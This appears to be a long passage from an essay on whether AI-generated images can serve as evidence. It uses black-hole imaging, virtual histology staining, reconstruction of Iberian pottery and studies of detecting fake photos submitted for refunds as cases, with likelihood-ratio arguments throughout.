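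Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87\**. They built a diffusion model that receives the error-free combinations of measurements much as an ordinary image generator receives a prompt. Unlike a prompt such as "flooded street", these measurements depend on the actual object being depicted. The researchers trained separate versions for squares of sky 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds wide. On the best night of each year they studied (2017, 2018 and 2021), they found a ring at all three widths. The ring was sometimes less clear on nights with poorer data, which may explain the critics' result. Its average diameter over eight nights was 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds.

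Their training pictures were mostly everyday photographs but included simple shapes, some of them rings. So the researchers removed the shapes, trained the model again and found no significant difference. The ring's width and the brightness of its centre again depended on the method.

Lai and colleagues used the collaboration's public recordings, so any fault that the collaboration failed to remove would also affect their analysis. The later observations reduce this worry because they came from different nights and included additional telescopes. Astronomers had also estimated the black hole's mass from the motions of nearby stars, which implied a ring of about 42.7 microarcseconds, and from the motions of gas, which implied about 22.6. The measured ring fits the estimate from the stars, which is encouraging evidence from outside imaging. It is not decisive, because a ring of either size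 would have matched one of the two estimates. Converting between size and mass also requires a factor of about 11 that comes from simulations, so the mass of 6.5 billion Suns that Lai and colleagues report depends on simulated black holes, although the ring itself does not.

Researchers have also begun to test the simulations. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *Sample-efficient evidence estimation of score based priors for model selection*, estimated how probable the real recordings are under each of five priors. All five led to pictures that fitted the recordings about equally well, but the gas simulations scored best, ahead of general space pictures, faces and handwritten zeros. The crescent model came last. It allows only a narrow range of pictures, and such a prior scores very badly when the truth lies outside that range. The real recordings also scored less than one standard deviation below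 the average for recordings of simulated black holes, while simulated recordings of a pigeon scored far lower.

An image can score well overall and still omit a particular feature. Feng and colleagues had noticed a faint patch of light to the southwest of the ring in pictures from three of their priors, but not in those from the crescent model, and could not tell how much of it came from the recordings. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, trained a model on simulations to which they had added varying amounts of extra light, then used it to estimate the amount of extra light from the real recordings. Depending on the night, the estimate was higher than for 89 to 97 per cent of 64 ordinary simulated black holes, and the patch appeared in the same place on all four nights. They also allowed for the ring being stretched into an ellipse, but could not tell from the recordings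 whether it was.

The patch may be the base of the jet of matter that M87's black hole shoots out, but newer observations don't yet confirm this. In *Probing jet base emission of M87\*, with the 2021 Event Horizon Telescope*, Saurabh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used pairs of telescopes that can detect more spread-out light. They found signs of faint light in the direction of the jet, but about 320 microarcseconds from the ring, far outside the pictures that Feng and colleagues made. They treat their figure for its brightness as an upper limit.

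If the simulations do leave out this light, training on more of them will not help. Feng and colleagues split their simulations in half, trained a model on each half, and got nearly the same results from both. The particular training pictures hardly mattered, as with the two networks that drew the same woman's face. But both halves came from the same physics, so both would be missing the same patch of light.

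Researchers also take a risk if they judge how uncertain a feature is by how much it varies among pictures from a single prior. *MIRA* (2026) tested several diffusion methods on simulated black-hole recordings, and none gave a spread of pictures that reliably matched the real uncertainty. Publishing only the most probable picture is no better. According to *Hierarchical Interferometric Bayesian Imaging* (2025), that picture matches the 2017 recordings more closely than their noise justifies and doesn't resemble the typical picture that fits them.

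### Staining a slide without the dye

Researchers can't check the width of M87's ring up close, but in medicine they can often compare a generated image with the real thing.

To diagnose cancer, pathologists look at thin slices of tissue under a microscope. An unstained slice is nearly transparent, so laboratories add dyes, usually haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. Staining can take tens of minutes, uses costly chemicals and permanently alters the slice. In virtual staining, a microscope measures the unstained slice, and a model computes what it would look like with the dyes. Developers commonly train the model on paired images of the same tissue before and after chemical staining.

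The unstained slice can supply a lot of information. *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025) describes a microscope that shines two wavelengths of ultraviolet light on the tissue and measures how it gives off the absorbed energy, partly as light and partly in other forms. Different tissues respond differently, so a purple nucleus in the generated image can depend on a nucleus in that patient. The researchers note that fungi show up in the raw measurements, so the model has data to base their appearance on. If a structure left no trace in the measurements, the model could only guess, as Grok did with the agent's chin.

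*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Virtual Histopathology* reports a preliminary test of this type of microscope on 16 skin specimens, 13 of them cancerous and 3 benign. Pathologists diagnosed each specimen from a virtual H&E slide and from a chemically stained one. The two diagnoses agreed 95.5 per cent of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated a statistic called kappa:

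κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.929, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 37 per cent of the time. Pathologists also disagree with one another about ordinary slides. Their agreement here was 92.9 per cent on the chemically stained slides and 95.5 per cent on the virtual ones, so the virtual stain doesn't seem to have added much disagreement.

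The results for detecting cancer match what seven readings of every specimen would give. On the virtual slides, that means readers recognised cancer in 88 of 91 readings and wrongly reported it in 1 of 21 readings of benign tissue. The likelihood ratio for a report of cancer is then:

(88 / 91) / (1 / 21) ≈ 20

The chemically stained slides gave a ratio of only about 7, because readers wrongly reported cancer three times on them, compared with once on the virtual slides. A difference of two readings is far too small to show that the virtual stain is better. The study had just three benign specimens, so its margin of error for the virtual slides includes ratios below 4.

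The small sample also makes the favourable results uncertain. Even if the virtual stain had misled nobody on any of the 16 specimens, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17 per cent, since a stain with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

*Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies* reports a more demanding comparison. Three pathologists for each organ assessed slides from 27 lung patients and 33 heart patients whose tissue was not used in training. They saw the virtually and chemically stained versions of each case at least three weeks apart, to make them less likely to remember it.

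The questions pathologists are asked matter as much as the number of patients. In *Artificial intelligence assisted multi-model pathological diagnosis of breast cancer*, five specialists scored 18 pairs of pictures from "unacceptable" to "excellent", and the scores for virtual and chemical stains did not differ significantly. But a model can get an excellent score for nuclei by inventing neat ones. *Deep Learning-Enabled Virtual Multiplexed Immunostaining of Label-Free Tissue for Vascular Invasion Assessment* used a better question. Three pathologists looked at 85 pairs of pictures, without knowing which were virtual, and judged whether the stain marked cells it was not supposed to mark. If they find this error in the virtual picture but not in the chemical one, the model has probably put colour where it doesn't belong.

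### Finding structures that the model invented

Pathologists can't compare every virtual slide with a chemically stained one, so developers use automatic scores. Simple scores are poor at detecting invented structures because they average the error over the whole image, so one false nucleus barely changes them.

*Pathology-Guided Virtual Staining Metric for Evaluation and Training* (2025) also argues that standard scores reward accurate texture instead of the features pathologists need for a diagnosis. It proposes a score based on pathology and uses it to train models as well as evaluate them. Such a score could help developers discover that a model tends to invent structures. But it compares a virtual slide with its chemically stained counterpart, so it can't flag an invented structure in a new patient who has no chemically stained slide. And once developers train a model to do well on a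 score, a high score is weaker evidence that the model is accurate. *Autofluorescence Virtual Staining System for H&E Histology and Multiplex Immunofluorescence*, a study of lung cancer that relied mainly on computed comparisons, concludes that pathologists still need to test whether virtual stains lead to accurate diagnoses.

The black-hole programs calculate what the telescopes would have recorded if each candidate picture were accurate. A laboratory could check a virtual slide in a similar way, without a chemical slide. It would train a second model to predict the unstained measurements from the virtual slide, then compare the predictions with the real measurements. An invented nucleus should produce a mismatch, because a real nucleus would have absorbed ultraviolet light. But the check would miss any invented detail that would not change the measurements, much as the false ring fitted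 the recordings of two blobs.

Another weakness of checking against known answers is that it covers only patients like those in the study, which more careful scoring can't fix. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare tumour, a study of 16 patients has a 98 per cent chance of including none, and even a study of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance. The training slides may also contain few or no examples, so the cases nobody checked are the ones where the model is most likely to turn the tumour into something more common. Using a different microscope or preparing the slices differently could cause similar problems.

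Changing the prior could help here. A hospital could run the same measurements through two models trained on slides from different places and send a slice for chemical staining wherever the two images showed different structures. This would work for a tumour that only one model had been trained on, but if both had been trained only on common tumours, their images might contain the same mistake. Astronomers can use this kind of check less easily. They test their methods on known answers, but they have to make up the sources themselves, so the test would leave out a black hole unlike anything they imagined, just as the training slides leave out the rare tumour.

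### Looking at the picture and trusting the tests

The newspaper picture of the black hole shows the ring, its thickness and its dark centre equally clearly. It does not show that the diameter comes from the recordings, while the thickness depends heavily on the method. Astronomers found that out by making many pictures with different assumptions, and most readers know it only because astronomers have said so. Readers therefore know about the ring more from testimony than from seeing it, although the picture helps them understand what the astronomers found.

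A pathologist's position is different, because she can't learn from a validation study whether a particular patient has cancer. She has to examine the virtual slide as she would a chemically stained one. The study gives her a reason to rely on what she sees. Without it, the slide might look exactly the same, but she couldn't tell whether its purple clusters came from the patient or from the training slides.

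Virtual stains need validation even if knowledge requires only a reliable method, which may be true. On that view, the pathologist could know that the patient has cancer as long as the model is reliable, even if nobody had tested it, just as people learn things by looking without first studying their eyes. But people check their eyes all the time by touching and moving towards what they see, and failing eyesight usually produces a blur. A virtual stain can be wrong and still be perfectly sharp, so a hospital can't tell a reliable model from an unreliable one just by looking at their slides.

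The support also varies by feature. A study in which pathologists agreed about common skin cancers gives a reason to trust the crowded nuclei in a virtual slide, but not an odd structure absent from the tests. Virtual staining leaves the tissue intact, so a pathologist who notices such a structure can still have the same slice stained with dye. She won't think to do this if the model has replaced the structure with ordinary-looking tissue.

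## A broken Iberian pot: is a generated reconstruction evidence or a guess?

A pathologist can check a virtual slide by staining the same slice of tissue with dye, but an archaeologist usually can't check a reconstructed pot because the missing pieces are gone. Pots break easily, so excavators find far more fragments, called sherds, than whole vessels. Archaeologists use the shapes of pots to date layers of soil and work out which communities traded with each other. They still usually put broken pots together by hand, which is slow and wears the sherds.

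*IberianVoxel* (Navarro, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that completes broken pots in three dimensions. It works on wheel-made pots from the upper Guadalquivir valley in southern Spain, where the Iberians lived before the Romans came.

### How the program completes a pot

IberianVoxel is a generative adversarial network, an older design than the diffusion model, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator receives a fragment and draws the missing part. The discriminator receives a whole pot, which is either a real one or a fragment with its generated completion, and estimates the probability that it is real. If z is the fragment, G(z) the generated part and D the discriminator's estimate, the training score is the average of

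log D(real pot) + log(1 − D(z + G(z)))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this score and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives a real pot 0.9 and a completed one 0.2, the score is log 0.9 + log 0.8 ≈ −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives both 0.5, the score falls to about −1.39. The formula does not compare the completed pot with the pot the fragment came from. A completion does well if it fits the fragment and the whole pot looks like it belongs in the collection.

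The collection holds 1,001 pots in eleven shape classes. Navarro and colleagues had side-view profiles of the pots, so they rotated each profile around its axis on a computer and stored the resulting shape as a grid of 32 by 32 by 32 cells. They trained the program on 704 pots and kept 297 for testing. Another program simulated breaking each pot into sherds 16 times.

These choices limited what the program could learn. In a jar 32 centimetres tall, each cell is a centimetre wide, which is too coarse to show the fine shape of a lip. A pot made by spinning a profile can't have a handle on one side or a dent, so no pot in the training data had either. Simulated breaks are also cleaner than real ones. *Shandong pottery challenge reveals gap in AI reconstruction capability* (Zhao and Hu, 2026) reports on a contest to reassemble nearly 20,000 real sherds that had weathered for 3,000 years. AI did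 less well than people had hoped.

To score a completed pot, the researchers measured how far it overlapped with the real one:

2 × (cells in both pots) / (cells in generated pot + cells in real pot)

The average was about 0.70, so if a real pot and its reconstruction each filled 1,000 cells, they would share about 700. The program was much better at showing whether a pot was open, like a plate, or closed, like a jar. A separate classifier sorted the real test pots correctly 98.3 per cent of the time, and sorted pots completed from 15 to 20 per cent of the original correctly 98.6 per cent of the time. If mistakes were equally common for both kinds, the likelihood ratio would be 0.986 / 0.014, or about 70, so a reconstruction is strong evidence of whether a sherd from this collection came from a plate or a jar.

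Eleven archaeologists who specialise in Iberian pottery also rated ten completed pots. They gave an average of 2.09 for quality, where 2 means good and 3 means very good, and 3.93 out of 5 for Iberian style. They asked for a scale and a clearer view of the edges, which matter when judging style. They were asked about the pots' appearance, but not whether a completed pot matched the original.

### A diffusion model on Greek vases

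Researchers have since tried diffusion models on similar problems. In *Cultural Heritage 3D Reconstruction with Diffusion Networks*, Jaramillo and Sipiran (2024) used one to repair heritage objects in three dimensions. They found that the model could reproduce the objects' shapes accurately, though their variety caused difficulties.

*ATHENA*, a 2026 study by Tsavalias, Volioti and Ampatzoglou, gives fuller evidence, but about painted surfaces instead of shapes. They covered patches of photographs of ancient Greek pottery and had eight methods fill them in. Each of the 558 test pictures had three patches, and a patch covered 18.3 per cent of the picture on average. The most accurate method by most measures was a version of Stable Diffusion with extra training on pottery. It also processed a mirrored copy of each picture and averaged the two results.

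Its score was 17.37 on a standard scale, which corresponds to a typical error of

10^(−17.37/20) ≈ 0.135

or about 13.5 per cent of the full range of brightness. The copy of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait was off by about 3 per cent. The extra training made almost no difference by itself, even though it used 4,472 pictures of pottery. Whatever the model had to go on came from the rest of the picture and from its original training.

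Six specialists, two of them archaeologists, gave the completed pictures 3.53 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.15 for apparent authenticity. They also compared undamaged originals with generated versions without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the generated version 23.4 per cent of the time. The researchers' target was 40 per cent, which none of the six reached. A blind comparison is a harder test than asking whether a picture looks good, but it still doesn't measure accuracy.

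Tsavalias and colleagues conclude that archaeologists should treat such pictures as candidates to inspect, not as evidence of the original. This is one answer to whether generated images can be evidence, a question philosophers have begun to ask.

### AlphaPot's missing piece

Khosrowi and Finn (2025), in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, imagine a much better successor to IberianVoxel called AlphaPot. It has been trained on a huge number of pottery scans, and it accurately completes test pots whose real shapes are known. An archaeologist gives it a broken pot that is missing the pieces she needs to tell where it came from, and AlphaPot generates a detailed, plausible reconstruction of the whole pot. Is this reconstruction a hypothesis that she should now look for evidence to support, or is it already evidence?

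The question is partly how much weight the archaeologist may put on the reconstruction. Khosrowi and Finn see no sharp boundary between hypotheses and evidence. A mere hypothesis has little support of its own, while evidence has enough to support further claims, such as that two communities traded. They also think that raising the probability of some claim is too weak a test for evidence, since many things do that. They instead compare the reconstruction with two things archaeologists already rely on: a similar pot found whole in the same layer of the same site, and the judgement of an expert who has studied many such pots.

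Philosophers have had a similar argument about computer simulations. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that a simulation is an argument that works out what follows from things scientists already know, such as equations and measurements. He thinks people can learn from this because they may not have believed the conclusion before. Sceptics conclude from the same view that a simulation only draws out what its builders put into it, whereas an observation can bring in something new. They regard a simulated result as a prediction that scientists still need evidence for.

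Wendy Parker replies in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* (2020) that a simulation's result can be evidence for one person even if it adds nothing to what the builders put in. She compares simulations with a pathologist who tells a patient that his tumour is benign. The patient hasn't seen the slides and couldn't read them, but the pathologist's word is evidence that good medical evidence exists, which Parker calls higher-order evidence. If the pathologist is reliable, the pathologist's word is also evidence that the tumour is benign.

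A weather forecast works the same way for most of us. Someone who hears that tomorrow will be around 22°C doesn't have today's measurements or the equations, so she can gain knowledge that what she already knew wouldn't have justified. By contrast, an astrophysicist who simulates her own equations may be surprised by the result, but it follows from equations she already accepted, so Parker counts her knowledge as new only psychologically.

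AlphaPot's reconstruction is at least higher-order evidence, as Khosrowi and Finn say, because it is a sign that the surviving sherds, together with the thousands of pots in the training data, support a certain shape. An archaeologist who hasn't studied all those pots can learn something from it. But on Parker's account, a system is reliable only for a particular range of questions. Just as a system that forecasts well for Heathrow airport may do badly across Europe, one that completes known types of Iberian pot well may do badly on anything else.

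### Patterns that experts can't find

Khosrowi and Finn also explore a bolder claim, that a learning system's output might contain information that is new even to an archaeologist who had every pot in the training data in front of her. They call such output synthetic evidence. The builders of a climate simulation start with physical equations, but nobody has equations for what Khosrowi and Finn call the "grammar" of Iberian pottery. A learning system has to find the regularities itself, and it may find some that no expert could.

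An obvious objection is that the information was in the training data all along. Their answer depends on what a pattern is. On the view they call ontic, a pattern is a set of facts spread across many things, and it exists whether or not anyone notices it. On the epistemic view, a pattern comes into existence when someone sorts things into kinds and works out how the kinds are related. If the epistemic view is right and a learning system can do this sorting, the system creates patterns that the data did not already contain.

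For example, suppose that 90 per cent of narrow-necked jars have a slight dip in the shoulder, that only 30 per cent of wide-necked jars do, and that no archaeologist has noticed. An archaeologist then finds a jar that has the dip, but its neck is missing. If the two kinds of jar are equally common, the dip raises the probability that the neck was narrow from 50 to 75 per cent. AlphaPot might pick up this link and draw a narrow neck, which would give the archaeologist evidence that she could not use before.

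But the drawing is evidence only because potters tended to give the same jars both dips and narrow necks, long before anybody built AlphaPot. If the link existed only in how the system sorts pots, there would be no reason to expect the missing neck to follow it. So the epistemic view of patterns doesn't help much. Khosrowi and Finn partly grant this in a footnote, saying that the patterns a system creates may represent patterns already present in things. In that case, only the discovery of the link is new, and Parker's account already covers people who lack the background knowledge to see what the evidence supports.

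Their claim has a better defence. The astrophysicist's result follows logically from her equations, but nothing about the next jar's neck follows from a thousand other jars. Even an archaeologist who had memorised the whole collection would need a reason to think the link holds outside it. In that respect AlphaPot does go beyond the data it was given.

Her reason for trusting it would be its record on pots whose real shapes the researchers knew. Developers check virtual stains in the same way. These tests rely on observation, because somebody had to compare the reconstructions with real pots. The reconstruction can therefore support a belief that her own study of the collection did not, but much of that support comes from the tests.

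The tests can also miss patterns that come from the pictures rather than the potters. IberianVoxel learned from profile pictures whose scale could vary with the equipment settings. Suppose one museum's pictures made its plates look slightly thicker than they were. The program could learn this error and would still score well on test pots from the same museum. Khosrowi and Finn consider freedom from existing theory a possible strength of such systems, because it could correct experts' preconceptions, but they add that too much of it could lead a system to use misleading information that an expert would know to ignore.

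Researchers could test the bolder claim by giving specialists broken pots whose real shapes are known, letting them consult the whole collection, and asking them to draw the missing parts with and without AlphaPot's reconstruction. If the specialists drew more accurately with it, the system would have found something they had missed. The archaeologists who rated IberianVoxel's pots didn't draw any missing parts, so their ratings can't settle this.

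Even if AlphaPot performed very well, its reconstructions would be closer, as evidence, to an expert's judgement than to a whole pot from the same site. Digging up a whole pot can overturn what everybody believed about the site.

### A type nobody has seen

Suppose AlphaPot is right about 95 of every 100 pots of known types, and about no pot of an unknown type, since it has never had an example to learn from. A team uses it on 1,000 broken pots, of which 990 are ordinary and 10 are of a type that nobody has recorded. It will get about 940 right:

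0.95 × 990 ≈ 940

Its accuracy is 94 per cent, compared with 95 per cent without the strange pots. But it makes all 10 of them look like pots that archaeologists already know. If they were imports from a distant settlement, they might have been the only sign of contact between the two places. Khosrowi and Finn mention that reconstructions could help show that places traded, but these reconstructions would hide the evidence.

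The likelihood ratios show why high accuracy doesn't help. Say there are ten known types, equally common, and that AlphaPot's mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine. A reconstruction of one type then favours it over any other known type by

0.95 / (0.05 / 9) ≈ 170

This is excellent evidence for choosing between known types. But AlphaPot would return an ordinary-looking pot whether or not the pot was of an unknown type, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that it is of an unknown type stays at 1 per cent. A belief, based on the reconstruction, that the pot is ordinary is also insensitive, because the archaeologist would have believed the same thing about a strange pot.

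IberianVoxel's results partly support the worry about rare pots. Among the smallest fragments, its best class makes up about 32 per cent and has an average overlap score of 0.82, while its worst makes up only 1 per cent and scores 0.47. But another rare class, with 1.8 per cent of the fragments, scores 0.75, better than several classes with more examples. The researchers suggest that the best classes did well partly because they are open shapes that vary little. A rare pot that resembles common ones may be easy to complete, so rarity is a problem mainly when the pot is also unusual.

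An earlier adversarial network failed more visibly. In *3D Reconstruction of Incomplete Archaeological Objects Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Hermoza and Sipiran (2017) tested theirs on real archaeological objects, and some of the results had unexpected shapes. They had anticipated problems because these objects were built differently from those in the training set. An archaeologist can at least see from an odd shape that something is wrong. With a better generator, she might get a plausible jar and no such warning. Hermoza and Sipiran designed their program to accept a label for the object's culture or region, which could help when the archaeologist knows the culture, but sometimes she wants to use the reconstruction to identify it.

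Khosrowi and Finn suggest two features of generative systems that might help. A system can produce many reconstructions of the same pot, so the archaeologist doesn't have to rely on one. But all of them will be pots of the kinds it has learned, and close agreement among them may only mean that it never learned the right kind. Researchers can also retrain the system with extra copies of rare pots and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the sherds alone did not determine it. This is a good check, similar to the one astronomers made when they changed the training pictures used to reconstruct the black hole image.

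Extra copies of rare types are less useful as a long-term fix. Suppose a sherd fits a common type and a rare type equally well, and the common type is 99 times as frequent in the ground. For 100 such sherds, a system trained on equal numbers of each type would draw about 50 rare pots, when only about one of the sherds came from a rare pot. Extra copies also can't account for types that haven't been found.

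The system might be better if it could decline to answer. An archaeologist who doesn't recognise a sherd can say so, whereas a generator normally completes whatever it receives. Suppose a separate check on how well each sherd matches the training pots flags 8 of the 10 strange pots and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Of the roughly 58 flagged pots, 8, or 14 per cent, would really be new. A specialist could examine all 58 closely and have the clay analysed to find out where they came from. The check would miss a pot that was unusual only in its missing part.

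### Medieval scenes and a lost altarpiece

A sherd at least ties a reconstruction to one real pot, but many generated pictures of the past have no such tie. Venegas Ramos (2025), in *Plausibilidad y verosimilitud en el pasado sintético*, asked ChatGPT for a "historically accurate painting" of the Battle of Covadonga, where the nobleman Pelayo fought Muslim forces in northern Spain in the eighth century. The prompt specified chainmail, a conical helmet, a thick beard and misty, wooded mountains, and the picture shows the armour and mist. Like the funny hat in the portrait of Lincoln, these details came from the request, so the armour is no evidence of what Pelayo wore. No picture of the battle from the time exists, so the model can't have learned from one.

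Venegas Ramos explains the appeal of such scenes by distinguishing verisimilitude from plausibility. A picture has verisimilitude if it resembles its subject, or what the conventions of the time lead people to think the subject was like. It is plausible if it matches what the viewer expected. Painters have shown the death of Julius Caesar in similar ways since the Renaissance, so viewers readily accept another picture in the same style. *Epistemología de la imagen generativa*, a study of invented medieval scenes on social media, finds that they convince people through familiar styles from historical painting rather than through documents.

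Similarly, when archaeologists score IberianVoxel's pots for Iberian style, they are reporting how well the pots match their expectations. Their expectations are far better than the public's, because they come from handling real pots instead of watching films. But style ratings might well be low for an accurate reconstruction of an unknown type of pot, and high for a wrong one that shows an ordinary jar. So they can't be the main test of a system that archaeologists hope to learn something new from.

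The art historians Drimmer and Nygren (2023) raise a related objection in *Art History and AI*. They write that machine learning may change how we see the historical record but "cannot complete" it. Their example is the high altarpiece that Donatello made for the church of St Anthony in Padua, for which experts have proposed competing reconstructions. Nobody can check which is right, but a scholar's proposal can still persuade other scholars because they can examine the reasons for it and argue with them. Drimmer and Nygren think the opacity of machine learning makes such examination practically impossible.

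Nobody can check the reconstruction of a lost work, but researchers can test the method by breaking pots whose shapes they know and seeing how often a program restores them. The results apply to lost pots only if those pots resemble the surviving ones. They may not, because people often buried whole pots in graves and threw broken ones on rubbish heaps, and may have used different kinds of pot for each. The method is harder to test for Donatello's altarpiece, because there are plenty of Iberian plates but hardly any altarpieces like his.

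Drimmer and Nygren also warn that systems which predict from past patterns carry those patterns into the future. This could happen with pots. If a museum catalogued the 10 strange pots by their reconstructions, it would record 10 more ordinary jars. A program later trained on that catalogue would be even more likely to reconstruct a strange sherd as an ordinary jar.

A catalogue could avoid this by keeping the recorded part of each pot separate from the generated part. Navarro and colleagues already do so in their illustrations, where the original fragment is dark pink and the completion light pink, so readers can see how little of the pot the program was given.

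## Generated pictures offered as photographic evidence

Archaeologists can print the generated part of a pot in a paler colour because they don't want to fool anybody. A customer who wants to trick a seller into refunding a vase that arrived intact can type a sentence, get a picture of the vase in pieces, and send it as a photograph. The video in the *Puloka* case and the sharpened frame of Alex Pretti began as real recordings, but the picture of the broken vase did not.

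Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, cite reports of customers who allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, and of platforms that couldn't tell whether AI had altered the pictures. They also mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and imposed a sanction. They made 1,200 such pictures to test how well people and programs can detect them.

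### Twelve hundred fakes

The study began with 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, 20 in each of ten categories, including dented cars, spoiled food, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each photograph, including flaws such as poor lighting. Six image generators then each produced an image from every description.

In this procedure, GPT-4o turns a scene into words, as Walton's imagined machine does, and a generator turns the words back into a scene. A generated picture of a cracked phone therefore depends partly on a real cracked phone, because GPT-4o would have described an intact one differently. But the exact path of the crack came mostly from the generator. A claimant would also offer the picture as evidence about her own phone, which had no part in making it.

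The researchers recruited 136 adults online without requiring forensic training. Each saw 20 pictures, half of them real, and answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". Excluding the unsure answers, they were right 64.8 per cent of the time, mistaking 34.6 per cent of the fakes for real photographs and 35.8 per cent of the real photographs for fakes.

Four general-purpose AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged the same collection. The share of fakes that people and models caught varied enormously with the generator:

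| Generator | Caught by people (%) | Caught by the four AI models, on average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0 | 97.6 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4 | 40.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5 | 14.8 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5 | 5.9 |

People do slightly better on the hardest generators than the coin toss to which Tan and colleagues compare their results. A coin toss would reject half the real photographs, but people rejected only 35.8 per cent of them. They called 48.5 per cent of Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures fake, so if those pictures and real photographs were equally common beforehand, a picture that a person calls fake is 0.485 / 0.358 ≈ 1.35 times as likely to be from Gemini-3-Pro-Image as to be real. This is evidence, but it is too weak to justify a seller refusing a refund.

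The AI models made the opposite mistake. In 800 judgements they never classified a real photograph as fake, but they accepted most of the good fakes. A "fake" verdict is therefore a strong reason to doubt a picture, but a "real" verdict is almost no evidence that it is real, since on average the models gave it to 94.1 per cent of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes and 100 per cent of the real photographs, a ratio of about 1.06. The perfect record on real photographs also calls for some caution, because there were only 200 of them. A model that wrongly rejected 1.5 per cent of real photographs would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes. The researchers took the photographs from public collections and web searches, so some may have been in the models' training data.

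Asking several models instead of one helped little. If the four models had made their mistakes independently, all four would have missed the same fake about 10 per cent of the time. They did so 38.8 per cent of the time. Like the astronomers' four priors, the models could agree because they shared a weakness.

Programs built to detect generated images did even worse. One caught none of the 1,200 fakes, another caught 1.2 per cent, and the best caught 9.2 per cent. Such programs often fail on pictures from generators newer than their training data, and cropping or compressing a picture can also make them fail.

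### What gave the fakes away

People often judged the pictures by what they knew of ordinary life. One fake showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes, while all four AI models confidently called it real. The light, the plate and the crumbs all looked right, and GPT-5.1 cited features like these in its answer. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96 per cent of its explanations used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible faults.

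Looking for faults led people to call 51.3 per cent of the real receipts fake, because real photographs have faults too. They pointed to creases that didn't join up, crooked text and paper that wasn't a clean rectangle, all of which are normal in a receipt that has been carried in a pocket. Advice to look out for strange lettering would probably not have helped, since people were already looking for it.

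People's confidence matched their accuracy better than the models' confidence did. People were right about 30 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence 2 out of 7, and 82 per cent of the time when they rated it 7. GPT-5.1 was right 65 per cent of the time at level 5 but 29 per cent at level 7, because it often gave its highest rating when it judged a fake to be real. People's slowest answers were also their least accurate, probably because they spent the most time on the pictures they found hardest.

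Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), using pictures of people instead of damaged goods. They collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 participants on 149 real photographs and 450 generated pictures from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They sorted the flaws in generated pictures into five groups: impossible anatomy, a shiny or plastic look, objects that couldn't work, violations of physics such as wrong shadows, and behaviour that would be odd in the culture shown. Accuracy depended on which flaws a picture had, how complex the scene was, how long it was shown, and whether a person had selected it.

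Selection matters most when a picture is offered as evidence. Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 pictures and kept those that didn't look generated at first glance. Tan and colleagues took one picture per description from each generator and used them all. A dishonest claimant would behave more like Kamali's team, because she needs only one good picture and can throw the rest away. Tan's participants also knew that some pictures might be fake. For both reasons, viewers would probably catch fewer of a careful forger's fakes than the 2026 experiment suggests, and generators have improved since. But a court can question the claimant and ask to see the vase, which the participants could not do.

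### Do fakes take information away from real photographs?

A seller who has been fooled a few times by generated pictures may stop believing customers whose vases really did break. The philosopher Don Fallis argues that convincing fakes reduce not only people's confidence in genuine recordings but also the information those recordings carry.

Fallis follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in measuring information by the likelihood ratio. He compares genuine videos to coral snakes, whose red, yellow and black bands warn that they are venomous. If harmless king snakes with similar bands move into the area, the bands become a less reliable sign of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

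Suppose that when a parcel arrives damaged, the seller receives a convincing picture of the damage half the time. When a parcel arrives intact, such a picture turns up only 0.5 per cent of the time, perhaps because somebody photographed the wrong parcel. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.005 = 100. Now let a fake also turn up in a tenth of the cases that would otherwise have had no picture:

P(picture | damage) = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55

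P(picture | no damage) = 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.995 = 0.1045

The ratio falls to 0.55 / 0.1045, or about 5. If the seller thought there was a 10 per cent chance of damage before seeing the picture, it used to raise that to about 92 per cent, and now raises it to only 37 per cent. The fall begins long before fakes are common:

| Share of cases without a picture in which a fake turns up | Likelihood ratio | Probability of damage, starting from 10% |
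|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 34 | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 37% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 14% |

False pictures were so rare to begin with that a few fakes multiply their number many times over. If one in every hundred cases without a picture gets a fake one, the ratio falls by two-thirds.

The seller suffers this loss only because she can't tell the fakes from the photographs. An expert who can tell a coral snake from a king snake loses nothing when king snakes arrive, and neither does someone who knows where a picture came from when fakes appear. A resident who watches the Mill Street camera's own feed has no reason to lower its ratio of 90 because strangers are posting generated pictures of floods. But if the same frame reaches her through an anonymous account, she should trust it less, because it could be one of the fakes.

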